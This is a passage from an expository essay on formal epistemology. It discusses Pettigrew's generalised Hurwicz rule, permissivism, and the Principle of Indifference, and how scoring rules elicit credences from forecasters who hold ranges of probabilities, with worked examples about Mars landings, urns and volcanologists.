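The Hurwicz rule ignores everything between the best case and the worst. Suppose option A pays £1, £1.01 or £1,000.01, depending on which of three outcomes occurs, and option B pays £0.99, £999.99 or £1,000 for the same outcomes. A's lowest and highest payments are both a penny better than B's, so the rule ranks A above B for every λ, even though B pays almost £999 more in the middle case.

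Pettigrew avoids this with the generalised Hurwicz rule, which gives a separate weight to each position in the ranking, from the best case to the worst. These weights differ from probabilities because they belong to ranks rather than outcomes. A weight of 1/2 on the best case applies to whichever outcome is best for the option being considered.

| Weights on best, middle and worst cases | Credences in three possibilities, in any order |
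|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (minimax) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 |
| 3/4, 0, 1/4 (Hurwicz, λ = 3/4) | 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |

With three possibilities, the uniform credence is required exactly when the best case has a weight of at most 1/3 and the worst case a weight of at least 1/3. If the weights decrease from the best case to the worst, the required credences equal the weights. These results hold for every strictly proper rule that Pettigrew considers, because he scores all the propositions about the possibilities, including their negations, in the same way.

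Depending on the weights, the rule can thus recommend any set of credences that obeys the probability axioms. How much freedom people have depends on which weights are rational, and Pettigrew argues that at least some risk-seeking weights are. For example, someone who gives weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the best, middle and worst cases prefers an option worth 4, 1 or 0 to one worth 2 in every case, since the first scores 2.33. He sees nothing irrational in that preference. He wants every weight to be positive, so that nobody starts with a credence of zero in any possibility. He also suspects that extremely risk-seeking weights are irrational, but he knows of no argument that fixes the limit.

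### From indifference to permissivism

Pettigrew has therefore given up his 2016 conclusion. He now defends permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence can rationally have different credences. The idea comes from *The Will to Believe*, in which William James described two conflicting aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Pettigrew was already working on James's idea in *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015).

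James's point is easiest to see for beliefs that a person either has or lacks. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false one is worth −2, and suspending judgment is worth 0. Believing is then worthwhile only if the probability of truth is above 2/3. If a true belief is worth 2 and a false one −3, the threshold falls to 3/5. Two people with the same credence of 0.65 could therefore disagree about whether to believe, only because they value truth and error differently.

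The same approach doesn't work for credences. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.65, then 0.65 minimizes expected loss under every strictly proper scoring rule, whatever attitude to risk the scoring rule is supposed to represent. Pettigrew therefore puts the attitude to risk into the decision rule and uses that rule only to choose a prior, when there are no probabilities from which to calculate an expected loss.

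Schwarz's *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality* summarises this position and raises some worries about it. In another discussion of epistemic caution, Schwarz describes two people who hear the same testimony but form credences of 0.8 and 0.9 in a defendant's guilt, because one began more suspicious of witnesses. Schwarz suggests that it is natural to model their attitudes with different scoring rules. One example is the absolute rule, which on a yes/no question is the distance |x − q|. That rule can accommodate attitudes to risk only because it is improper.

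Pettigrew's permissivism extends to credences formed after evidence arrives. Suppose three scientists have priors of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 that there are cells on Europa, and a probe then detects a compound that is four times as likely to be present if there are cells as if there are none. Conditioning on this raises their credences to 0.57, 0.8 and 0.92. They agree about the evidence and how to use it, so their remaining disagreement comes from their priors. The scientists with priors of 0.25 and 0.75 may even have the same λ, 0.75, but have made different arbitrary choices.

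This result is unattractive for anyone who wants to learn about Europa from such forecasts, because a prior of 0.75 chosen this way contains no more information about Europa than a prior of 0.5. It doesn't prove that any of the scientists is irrational, since rationality in Pettigrew's sense concerns how well a person pursues accuracy given their own attitude to risk.

### Several choices in a row

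Minimax has another problem when a person uses it more than once. Pettigrew gives an example with three options, shown here as payments.

| Option | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £8 |
| B | £8 | £0 |
| C | £3 | £3 |

Someone first chooses between A and C, then between B and C, and the same outcome settles both choices. Minimax selects C each time, for a total of £6. Each choice looks cautious, but choosing A and then B would have paid £8 whatever happened. The Hurwicz rule leads to the same mistake whenever λ is below 3/8.

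A bolder rule doesn't solve the problem. Pettigrew shows that unless the generalised Hurwicz weights are all equal, the rule will, in some series of choices, select a combination that is certain to do worse than another.

The same thing can happen with credences. Suppose a forecaster without evidence considers separately whether each of three election candidates will win. Under Brier loss, minimax gives 0.5 each time, so the credences sum to 1.5. The total loss is 0.75 whoever wins, compared with 0.667 for credences of 1/3 each. With λ = 3/4, a forecaster who considers a proposition and its negation separately may hold 0.25 in both. The total loss is then 0.625 whether or not the proposition is true, compared with 0.5 for credences of 0.5 in both.

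Pettigrew responds that a person should use the rule only once, at the start of their epistemic life, to choose a complete set of prior credences, and should minimise expected loss afterwards. A single choice can't produce a dominated combination, so this protects his theory. But it offers little help to real forecasters, who usually receive questions one at a time and did not choose credences in all of them beforehand.

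Pettigrew also acknowledges that one could instead require that if a person is indifferent within each of two pairs of options, they remain indifferent when the options are added together. Combined with his other requirements, including that it shouldn't matter which outcome gets which payment, this leaves only the decision rule of taking a simple average over the outcomes. A forecaster who follows it under a strictly proper scoring rule must hold the uniform credence. This gives defenders of the Principle of Indifference an argument that doesn't need minimax. He rejects the added requirement because it would forbid every attitude to risk except neutrality. Someone who thinks it irrational to accept a guaranteed loss over a series of choices has less reason to reject it on those grounds.

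### Konek's rule

Jason Konek proposed a different rule for choosing priors in 2017. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he considers how accurate a person with a given prior should expect to be after seeing the evidence, under each possible chance. He then chooses the prior with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest of these expectations, instead of comparing the best and worst outcomes. The person's later accuracy then depends on how they handle evidence, and not on the luck of having a prior that suits the true chance.

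Suppose the botanist has ten orchid seeds, and inaccuracy is the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance. With Laplace's uniform prior, expected inaccuracy ranges from 0.0069 to 0.0174. With the Hodges–Lehmann prior it is always 0.0144, so there is no gap. With no seeds, no forecast removes the gap, but a forecast of 0.5 minimizes it, with inaccuracy ranging from 0 to 0.25. Minimizing the gap therefore gives the Europa scientist the minimax credence, but for a different reason.

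A small gap is not enough by itself. A botanist who is certain from the start that the chance is 0.5 will always forecast 0.5, so her expected Brier loss on the next seed is 0.25 whatever the true chance is. The gap in that loss is zero, but she never learns anything. The rule is therefore useful only if it measures accuracy about the chance itself. In the seed example, the prior it recommends also depends on how many seeds the botanist plans to sow, a weakness it shares with the Hodges–Lehmann rule.

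### Is the argument really about accuracy?

Williamson accepts the Principle of Indifference but thinks the reason for it is practical. His argument begins with four conditions on the loss from a credence in a proposition that turns out to be true. Full belief in a truth has no loss, and the loss increases as the credence falls. The loss depends only on the credence in that proposition, and losses on independent matters add up. These conditions require log loss, up to a choice of scale. Minimizing worst-case expected loss then gives the uniform credence whenever the evidence allows it.

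The mathematics is the same whether "loss" means inaccuracy or the harm a person can expect from acting on the credence. Williamson prefers the second, practical reading because the first conflicts with evidentialism, the view that beliefs are epistemically rational if and only if they are compatible with the evidence. If there is no evidence, every credence is compatible with it, even a credence of zero in a possibility that nothing has ruled out. An evidentialist therefore can't say that the evidence, or the pursuit of truth, requires equal credences.

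They can still say there are practical reasons to go beyond the evidence. In Williamson's example, a cancer patient knows that their chance of having a certain genetic profile is 0.7, and that people with the profile have a 0.8 chance of survival. The patient's chance of survival is then between 0.56 and 0.86, depending on the survival rate of people without the profile. If confidence improves survival, the patient has a good reason to adopt a credence near 0.86, even though the evidence supports that no better than a credence of 0.56.

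Williamson considers it perverse to defend the accuracy argument by redefining compatibility so that only the credences with the highest entropy count as compatible with the evidence. Under that definition, whenever the evidence is incomplete, a person who believed exactly what is true would have beliefs that are incompatible with true evidence. A better defence is to replace evidentialism with the weaker view that the evidence determines which credences are rational, perhaps with the help of other principles. Williamson agrees that the accuracy argument is consistent with this weaker view, so his objection persuades only those who accept evidentialism. Pettigrew's permissivism conflicts with both views, since it makes rational credences depend on attitudes to risk as well as evidence.

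The practical reading still relies on a worst-case rule, and extreme caution is no more required with money or safety than with accuracy. Its conclusion also depends on what is at stake. Williamson assumes that the person doesn't know which choices they will face, and under his conditions a given credence in the true outcome is equally bad whichever outcome is true. This is reasonable for the Europa scientist if nobody plans to act on the forecast. But a volcanologist advising a town knows that failing to evacuate before an eruption would be far worse than evacuating needlessly. The assumption therefore fails, and the practical argument gives the volcanologist no reason to treat the two errors alike or to hold 0.5.

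## How the answer depends on the way the possibilities are divided

Suppose someone who knows nothing about space flight has to forecast when people will first land on Mars. If the question is whether this will happen before 2030, the minimax credence is 1/2. If the possible answers are instead before 2030, in the 2030s, in the 2040s, and later or never, the minimax credence in each is 1/4. The forecaster's credence in a landing before 2030 is half as high in the second case, although their evidence is the same.

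Minimax requires a list of possibilities, because the list determines which cases can be the worst. An event that covers k of the n possibilities on the list gets a credence of k/n. If "before 2030" is one of four possibilities, it gets a credence of 1/4. Replacing it with 2027, 2028 and 2029 makes six possibilities and raises the credence to 3/6, or one half. A suitable list can produce any fraction between 0 and 1, so choosing a list is partly like choosing a prior.

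Which credence is better depends on which questions the scoring rule covers. The table compares three forecasts under Brier loss. Each forecast divides the remaining credence equally among the three later answers.

| Credence in a landing before 2030 | Worst loss, yes/no question | Worst loss, four-way question | Worst total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.357 | 0.413 | 0.837 | 0.964 |
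| 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.75 | 1.313 |

A forecaster who must answer both questions consistently, with the losses added together, should report 5/14, or about 0.357. Giving one question more weight moves the answer towards 1/2 or 1/4, depending on which question it is.

Imagining more possibilities does not by itself change the minimax report. If only the yes/no question is scored, the minimax report is 1/2 even for someone who can imagine a thousand later dates, since the loss is the same on all of them. Under the condition Pettigrew calls Coarse Grain Indifference, merging possibilities that make no difference to either of two options should not affect whether a person is indifferent between the options. Minimax satisfies this condition. Its answer changes between the two Mars questions because the four-way question also scores the forecaster's credences in the later dates.

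### Dividing as finely as possible

In 2016, Pettigrew argued that people without evidence should divide their credence equally over the finest set of possibilities their concepts allow. He later illustrated the idea with his six-year-old godson, who knew only the names of the three candidates in the 2020 US presidential election: Joe, Donald and Jo. The godson could give 1/3 to each. He could also give 1/2 to Joe winning and 1/2 to Joe losing, then split the second half between Donald and Jo. The 2016 argument requires the first answer, because the godson can tell all three outcomes apart. Williamson similarly defines a person's basic possibilities as the most fine-grained set they can entertain or express.

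This gives each person a single answer, which stays the same under some changes in how the possibilities are divided. If the godson also considers whether a coin will land heads, each of his three possibilities splits into two, and Joe's probability of winning is still 2/6, or 1/3. But a person who can distinguish only "Joe wins" from "Joe loses" should give Joe 1/2 on the same evidence. Pettigrew points out this consequence, which means that someone can change their credence in an event just by learning new words.

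The results are stranger for dates. Suppose the Mars forecaster lists every year from 2027 to 2099 separately and puts everything else under "2100 or later, or never". That makes 74 possibilities, so a landing before 2030 gets 3/74, or 0.041, and no landing before 2100 gets 1/74, or 0.014. If the forecaster lists months instead, no landing before 2100 gets only 1/877. Someone who knows nothing about space flight would then be 99.9% confident of a landing before 2100, only because they divided the time before 2100 into months. They could avoid this by splitting "never" into many reasons for failure, but they would need some basis for deciding how many.

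We can't use accuracy to choose the list of possibilities either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty, which Jennifer Carr began to investigate in 2015. Credences of 0.5 in a proposition and 0.5 in its negation have a total Brier loss of 0.5. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in the proposition and no opinion about its negation has a loss of only 0.25, so counting total loss rewards people for having fewer opinions. Using the average loss per opinion removes this advantage, but then the best choice is to have a single opinion, a credence of 1 in something that is true by definition.

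Some defenders of indifference appeal to reasons for belief instead of lists of possibilities. Novack, in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, starts from the principle that people with no more reason to believe A than B should not believe A more than B. Lists like those for Mars seem to refute this principle, because "before 2030" cannot have the same credence as "not before 2030" and also the same credence as "in the 2030s" and "in the 2040s". Roger White replied that in such examples the person does have more reason to believe one of the possibilities. Novack accepts the principle but thinks White's defence uses false premises. Even if White is right, a minimax forecaster can't use his reply, because minimax depends only on losses, not on reasons for belief.

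Although Pettigrew has given up his 2016 argument, he does not claim to have found a rule that gives the same answer for every list. In fact, he shows that Coarse Grain Indifference conflicts with two other attractive conditions. This is easiest to see with two lottery tickets about the Mars landing:

- Ticket A pays £10 if the landing is before 2030.
- Ticket B pays £10 if the landing is before 2030 or in the 2030s.

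Ticket B is never worse than ticket A and sometimes better, so a person should prefer B. But suppose that, without evidence, only the number of possibilities that carry a prize matters. If the possibilities are before 2030, in the 2030s, and later or never, B is as good as a ticket that pays unless the landing is before 2030, because each pays in two of the three. If the last two possibilities are merged into "not before 2030", that ticket is as good as A, because each pays in one of the two. A and B are therefore equally good, which contradicts the preference for B.

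Minimax avoids the contradiction by treating A and B as equally good, since each can pay nothing. Pettigrew instead keeps the preference for B and gives up Coarse Grain Indifference. He argues that a person who cares about risk may reasonably treat three cases differently from two, because three cases include a middle one as well as a best and a worst. His generalised Hurwicz rule therefore needs a separate set of weights for each number of cases, and the weights for two cases don't determine those for three. The answer still depends on how the possibilities are listed, but he no longer expects everyone with the same list and evidence to agree.

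### Three tests of a pump

How the possibilities are listed also affects what a forecaster can learn. Suppose a new pump faces three pass/fail tests. A forecaster who minimizes worst-case loss over the eight possible sequences of results gives each sequence a probability of 1/8. A forecaster could instead give 1/4 to each possible number of passes (zero, one, two or three) and split each 1/4 equally among the sequences with that many passes.

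| Results | Uniform over sequences | Uniform over number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Each sequence with two passes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Each sequence with one pass | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| No passes | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If the pump passes the first two tests, only two sequences remain: three passes, or two passes and then a failure. The first forecaster gave these sequences equal credence, so the forecaster's credence that the pump will pass the third test is still 1/2. The second forecaster's credence rises from 1/2 to (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4, which agrees with Laplace's rule.

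The first forecaster's credence in another pass is still 1/2 even after a thousand passes in a row. This is why Myrvold rejects the extreme caution behind the uniform credence. Pettigrew notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same problem when he tried to identify uniquely rational priors for inductive logic.

A forecaster who uses minimax here gives up learning from the tests in return for a fairly small reduction in worst-case loss. Uniform credence over the eight sequences has a Brier loss of 0.875 whatever happens. The credences that allow learning have a loss of 0.667 if the pump passes every test or fails every test, which is when there is most to learn, and a loss of 1 otherwise. Minimax compares only worst cases, so it favors uniform credence, whose worst-case loss is 0.125 lower.

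The Hurwicz rule does not solve the problem. Myrvold finds that it allows some learning, "but not the sort that one would expect". For example, if the weight on the best case is 0.3, the rule gives 0.3 to one sequence and 0.1 to each of the other seven. What the forecaster learns then depends on which sequence they happened to favour:

- If they favour three passes, two passes raise their credence in a third from 0.6 to 0.75. But if the first test is a failure, their credence in a pass on each remaining test stays at 1/2, whatever happens next.
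- If they favour pass, fail, pass, a pass on the first test lowers their credence in a pass on the second from 0.4 to 0.33.

### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew replies with the example of an urn that contains four balls, either one green and three purple or three green and one purple. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. There are eight possibilities, because each of the two mixes allows four sequences of draws. If the person spreads their credence evenly over all eight, drawing a green ball first doesn't change their credence in either mix, or their credence of 1/2 that the second ball will be green.

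The natural remedy is the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances. Given the urn with three green balls, the credence in green on each draw should be 3/4, and given the other urn it should be 1/4. If the two urns start with equal credence, drawing a green ball first raises the credence in the mostly green urn to 3/4 and the credence that the next ball will be green to 5/8.

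Pettigrew's generalised Hurwicz rule permits these credences only for people who like risk, since they must put a total weight of at least 9/16 on the best and second-best of the eight cases. If the chance of green were known to be either 1/8 or 7/8, the required weight would be at least 49/64. It would be odd if people had to like risk to learn from an urn, and odder still if how much they had to like it depended on the possible chances of green.

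He therefore considers a version of the rule that ranks the possible chances instead of the outcomes. The person calculates the expected loss of their credences for each urn, then applies the weights to those expected losses. Under this version, a cautious person adopts the credences that allow learning. These credences have an expected Brier loss over the eight possibilities of 0.805 for either urn, compared with 0.875 for the uniform credences. Minimax over outcomes rules them out because their loss is 1.133 if the least likely sequence for the actual urn occurs.

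Pettigrew is not confident about choosing between the two versions, and he accepts both as rational. In *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, Pettigrew (2022) concludes that the uniform prior must be permitted, even if we dislike its scepticism about learning, but is no longer mandatory. This answers the objection that his theory prevents people from learning. The objection still applies to minimax over outcomes, which requires the uniform prior.

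The version that ranks chances also depends on the list of possibilities. Suppose the urn might contain two balls of each colour, so the chance of green could be 1/2. If the Brier loss covers only the four sequences of draws, the cautious forecaster gives each of them 1/4 and learns nothing about the second draw from the first. The botanist's forecast stayed at 0.5 after any number of failures for the same reason. The forecaster learns from the draws only if the loss also covers the contents of the urn, in which case the credence in a second green ball rises from 0.5 to 0.57 after the first.

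### Questions with no last answer

The question "In which year will people first land on Mars?" has no last possible answer, and minimax fails completely for such questions under log loss. Let q(k) be the credence in the kth possible year. The credences sum to at most 1, so q(k) gets arbitrarily close to zero as k grows, and the penalty −ln q(k) has no upper limit. Every forecast has an infinite worst-case loss, so minimax gives no reason to prefer a sensible forecast to a foolish one.

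Brier loss never becomes infinite, but it has a different problem. If S is the sum of the squared credences, the loss when the landing happens in year k is

1 − 2q(k) + S.

Since q(k) can be arbitrarily close to zero, the worst-case loss is 1 + S. Spreading credence equally over the first 100 years gives a worst-case loss of 1.01, and over the first 1,000 years, 1.001. The forecaster can always get closer to 1 by spreading credence further, but can never reach it, because S is zero only if every credence is zero, so no minimax credence exists. Minimizing worst-case regret doesn't help if every probability distribution is possible, because the worst cases include distributions that make one year certain. These have no entropy to subtract, so the regret equals the loss.

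Williamson restricts his argument for indifference to finite sets because infinite ones cause complications and inconsistencies. Other accuracy arguments work better for infinite sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean Walsh extended the Brier loss to infinitely many propositions and showed that credences violating the probability axioms are still certain to do worse than some alternative. His argument compares forecasts in every case, so it does not require a lowest worst-case loss to exist.

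One solution is to choose a cut-off date and put everything from that date onwards, including "never", into one category. The number of possibilities is then finite, and the minimax credence is uniform.

| Cut-off (start of year) | Possibilities | Credence in a landing before 2030 | Credence in a landing after the cut-off, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 9 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 2050 | 24 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
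| 2100 | 74 | 0.041 | 0.014 |
| 3000 | 974 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The choice of cut-off changes the credence in a landing before 2030 by a factor of more than 100. Anyone who sets a prior over the arrival date of a new technology, including advanced AI, faces a similar choice.

The forecaster can instead restrict the set of probability distributions. Suppose they know that the expected date of the landing is 2036, which is year 10 if 2027 is year 1. The straight-line argument from the ferry example then gives a definite forecast. For log loss, the forecast assigns 2027 a probability of 0.1 and each later year 0.9 times the probability of the year before. The probability of a landing before 2030 is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, and the expected log loss is 3.25 for every distribution with that expected date.

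For Brier loss, the probabilities fall in a straight line and reach zero after 2054. A landing before 2030 gets a probability of 0.200, and the expected loss is at most 0.953. The forecaster is certain of a landing by the end of 2054, although nothing they know rules out a later date.

Both forecasts rely on knowing the expected wait for a Mars landing, and a forecaster with no reliable prior is unlikely to have a reliable estimate of it. Knowing the expected wait also means knowing that the landing will happen, because any chance of no landing would make the expected wait infinite. If the expected wait were 50 years instead of 10, the log-loss forecast for a landing before 2030 would fall from 0.271 to 0.059.

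### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Sometimes the forecaster can't list the possibilities. Pettigrew quotes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls three objects from a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga asks how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be more toothpaste, but nobody could list everything the bag might contain.

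Suppose the onlooker thinks the first three objects are no guide to the fourth, and lists only toothpaste and sea creatures. Minimax gives 1/2 to each and guarantees a Brier loss of 0.5. If the stranger then pulls out a trumpet, the Brier loss is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, because the onlooker gave the trumpet no credence, and the log loss is infinite. A third category, "something else", would have covered the trumpet and raised the guaranteed Brier loss only to 0.667.

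But minimax provides no good way to set the credence in "something else". That credence is 1/3 with two named categories and 1/10 with nine. The lower credence would make sense if the longer list left fewer surprises, but the credence would fall just as much if the onlooker reached nine by naming different brands of toothpaste.

When people become aware of a new possibility, they have to revise their credences. Conditioning can't do this, because it only redistributes credence among possibilities already on the list. Economists call the problem unawareness. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the credences in the old possibilities in the same ratios to each other when a new one appears. If the onlooker adds "musical instrument" to a list of toothpaste, sea creatures and something else, minimax lowers toothpaste and sea creatures from 1/3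 each to 1/4 each, which keeps their ratio the same, as the rule requires. But if the onlooker instead divides toothpaste into regular and travel-sized, minimax raises toothpaste to 1/2 and lowers sea creatures to 1/4. Toothpaste becomes twice as likely as sea creatures, although the onlooker has only noticed that it comes in two sizes.

A person may also get evidence that they could not have described beforehand. For such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jason Konek's proposal that the person add a proposition after the experience that refers to it, such as "I learned that". They then decide how likely the experience would have been under each of the old possibilities, and use those probabilities to update. This method keeps what they already knew, but they can choose the probabilities only after seeing the result.

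Unawareness also poses a difficulty for Pettigrew's single choice of all priors, because the person making that choice is what David Lewis called a superbaby, someone with no evidence but a full set of concepts. In the blog post *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020), Pettigrew accepts that real people are not like this, because "evidence and conceptual resources grow together". He replies that the superbaby still represents the common situation of a person who knows a lot about other topics but has no evidence about a new one. The Europa scientist is in this situation. But a person who chooses new priors for each new topic uses the rule many times, which the single choice was meant to avoid.

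## What a scoring rule draws out of a forecaster who has no single probability

Suppose a town council asks two volcanologists whether a nearby dormant volcano will erupt in the next ten years and scores both by Brier loss. Both report 0.30. The first has studied many similar volcanoes and is confident that the chance is 0.30. The second knows only that the chance is between 0.02 and 0.30, and reports 0.30 because it has the highest entropy in that range. The council can't tell from the reports that the second volcanologist thinks the chance might be as low as 0.02.

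Strict propriety covers only the first volcanologist, who has a single probability. The second volcanologist has a different best report for each probability in the range, so their answer depends on how they choose among reports that do well under different probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, compare three ways of choosing:

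- Under E-admissibility, a report is acceptable if it has the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the set.
- Under maximality, a report is unacceptable only if some other report has a lower expected loss for every probability in the set.
- A worst-case forecaster picks the report whose highest expected loss is lowest.

The first two differ only if the set has gaps. Suppose someone finds a coin outside a factory whose coins each have either a 0.25 or a 0.75 chance of heads.

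| Decision rule | Possible reports, eruption | Possible reports, factory coin |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | anything from 0.02 to 0.30 | 0.25 or 0.75 |
| Maximality | anything from 0.02 to 0.30 | anything from 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Worst case, Brier loss | 0.30 | 0.5 |

Under either of the first two rules, the full list of acceptable reports would show the council the volcanologist's range. But the council pays for only one report, so the volcanologist has no incentive to disclose the others. The list is the same for every strictly proper scoring rule, but the worst-case report can depend on the rule. Schervish and colleagues give a rule whose loss for a report of q is 1 − 3q² + 2q³ if the event happens and 2q³ if it does not. Its minimax credence is about 0.577. A forecaster with a range of 0.4 to 0.7 who minimizes worst-case expected loss would report about 0.577 under this rule and 0.5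 under Brier loss.

A forecaster who minimizes worst-case loss can give even stranger answers to a series of questions. Suppose a forecaster with no evidence about the first Mars landing must give the probability that it will happen before 2030 and the probability that it will happen before 2040, with the Brier losses added together. Reporting 0.5 for both guarantees a total loss of 0.5. Reporting 1/3 and 2/3, which gives each of the three periods the same probability, risks a loss of 0.556. The worst-case forecaster therefore answers 0.5 twice, which implies that there is no chance of a landing in the 2030s. If 2030 arrives without a landing, conditioning on these answers would make the forecaster certain that nobody will land before 2040. A reader who took the two numbers for beliefs would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had strong evidence against a landing in the 2030s.

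### A general account of the best report

*Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019) gives a single formula for the best report under all of these attitudes except indecision. Scores are treated as rewards, and the formula uses a hypothetical market where the forecaster can buy securities that each pay one unit if a particular outcome occurs. Let G(p, w) be the highest utility the forecaster could reach with a budget of w at security prices p. Let V(p) be the negative entropy, which is the expected reward from reporting p when p is the true probability. The best report is the p that minimizes G(p, V(p)).

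A forecaster with a single credence π who cares only about expected reward would expect to gain without limit by trading at any prices other than π. G is therefore infinite everywhere except at π, so the forecaster reports π under every strictly proper rule. For a worst-case forecaster with a set of probabilities, G is infinite outside the set and equals the budget inside it. The best report is the member of the set with the smallest V, which agrees with the maximum-entropy theorem.

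The formula also covers forecasters who dislike risk. Chambers and colleagues show that if a forecaster's aversion to a gamble does not depend on their wealth and the log rule sets the payments, the forecaster raises each probability to the power 1/(1 + s) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here s is the size of the stakes multiplied by the forecaster's risk aversion. When s = 1, the forecaster takes square roots before rescaling, so a credence of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.75. Their version for sets of probabilities implies that a volcanologist with the range [0.02, 0.30] and the same risk aversion would report about 0.396, which is outside that range. An equally risk-averse colleague who was certain the probability was 0.30 would give the same report.

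Smaller payments reduce the effect of risk aversion. If a quadratic rule pays between $0 and $10, and the forecaster's risk aversion is 0.01 per dollar (high compared with most estimates), the report differs from the true credence by at most about 10% of that credence. Experimenters can also pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, which in theory removes the effect, although some experiments have found that tickets work less well than money. Neither method helps with a worst-case forecaster who is otherwise neutral about risk. That forecaster reports the member of the range with the highest entropy, which is 0.30 whether the payment is $10, $10,000 or a number of lottery tickets.

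The council may also want the second volcanologist to learn more. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* points out that a proper rule may not pay an analyst enough to cover the cost of research. The second volcanologist would pay nothing for a survey that could only raise the lower end of the range, because the survey would change neither their report nor their guaranteed loss.

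### Adding a payment for the event

The council can recover the range by also paying the volcanologist according to whether the volcano erupts. Let c be an extra loss that applies only if it does, so that a negative c is a bonus. As with the Europa scientist's bonus, this moves the minimax credence to (1 + c)/2. With a range of probabilities, the argument has three steps:

1. Someone who knows the true probability p and reports it has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + cp.
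2. The slope of this expression is 1 + c − 2p, so the curve rises until p = (1 + c)/2 and then falls.
3. By the maximum-entropy theorem, the worst-case forecaster reports the highest point of the curve within the range, which is the point nearest (1 + c)/2.

If c = −1, the peak is at 0, so the forecaster reports the lower end of the range. If c = 1, the peak is at 1, so they report the upper end.

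| Extra loss if the event happens (c) | Peak | Report, sure of 0.30 | Report, range 0.02 to 0.30 | Report, range 0.10 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The bonus also gives the volcanologist a reason to research the lower end. With c = −1, the guaranteed loss is minus the square of the lower end, so raising that end from 0.02 to 0.29 lowers the guaranteed loss by about 0.084.

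Chambers and colleagues prove a more general result for any forecaster whose preferences don't change when every payment rises by the same amount. By varying the extra payment attached to each outcome, an experimenter can recover the forecaster's whole set of probabilities, apart from any gaps in it, as well as their attitudes to risk and ambiguity (the economists' term for not knowing the probabilities).

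The two-payment method relies on the forecaster considering each payment separately. If the council offers one volcanologist both schemes and pays out on both, the bonus and the penalty cancel, leaving two ordinary Brier losses. The volcanologist then does best to report 0.30 twice, which guarantees a total expected loss of at most 0.42. Reporting 0.02 and 0.30, as the council hoped, risks an expected loss of about 0.50. Tossing a coin afterwards to decide which scheme counts doesn't help if the volcanologist averages over the toss before looking for the worst case, because this halves the expected losses but leaves the same incentive to report 0.30 twice. Chambers and colleagues recognise that people hedge between separate payments, and their own procedure draws the extra payment at random after the forecaster has described their preferences. This also works only if the forecaster considers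 each possible draw separately instead of hedging across all of them. The council could avoid the problem by tossing the coin before asking, but would then learn only one end of the range from each volcanologist.

### Stakes the council doesn't know about

A personal stake in the event has the same effect as an official payment. Suppose the second volcanologist owns a hotel on the mountain, and an eruption would cost them 0.6 on the scale of the Brier loss. Their c is 0.6 before the council adds anything. If their probabilities for an eruption range from 0.10 to 0.70, they report 0.70, while a colleague with the same evidence and no hotel reports 0.50.

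The stake also interferes with the council's method. With a bonus of 1 for an eruption, the hotel owner's total c is −0.4 and the peak is at 0.3. If the owner's range were 0.02 to 0.30, the owner would report 0.30, and the council would wrongly conclude that the owner was certain. A larger bonus solves this, because the owner reports the lower end of the range whenever the total is −1 or less. The council therefore needs to know only an upper limit on the stake, not its exact size.

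Stakes that change the value of the payment itself are worse, because they also distort the reports of forecasters with definite credences. Schervish and colleagues mention a forecaster whose report depends on which of two currencies the Brier loss is paid in, because the exchange rate depends on the event. Suppose the loss is paid in a local currency that would lose half its value after an eruption. A volcanologist with a credence of 0.30 in an eruption then gives errors half as much weight if the volcano erupts, and minimizes expected loss by reporting 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18.

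### Scoring the range itself

The usual check on a series of forecasts gives volcanologists no reason to make their ranges narrow, which is the problem with the simpler approach of asking each one for a range and scoring that. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a set of interval forecasts calibrated if the number of events that happen is between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. A forecaster who says "0.02 to 0.30" for each of 100 volcanoes passes if between 2 and 30 of them erupt, and one who says "0 to 1" about everything always passes.

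A scoring rule for ranges therefore has to reward narrow ones, and people differ in how much they value precision. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, study this trade-off for programs that may give several labels for an image instead of one. In their formula, an answer with two labels, one of them right, scores (θ + 1)/4 times as much as a single right label, where θ is between 1 and 3. This ranges from half as much at θ = 1, which is what picking one of the two labels at random would score on average, to the same score at θ = 3. They find a user's θ by repeatedly showing the user the results of two classifiers and asking which they prefer.

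For ranges of probabilities, no choice of trade-off makes honesty the best policy for everyone. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, state the result in a simple form. They call a rule proper if an honest report has an expected loss no higher than any other report's, for every probability in the forecaster's set. The only rules that meet this condition give all reports the same loss. For a yes/no question, the reasoning is short:

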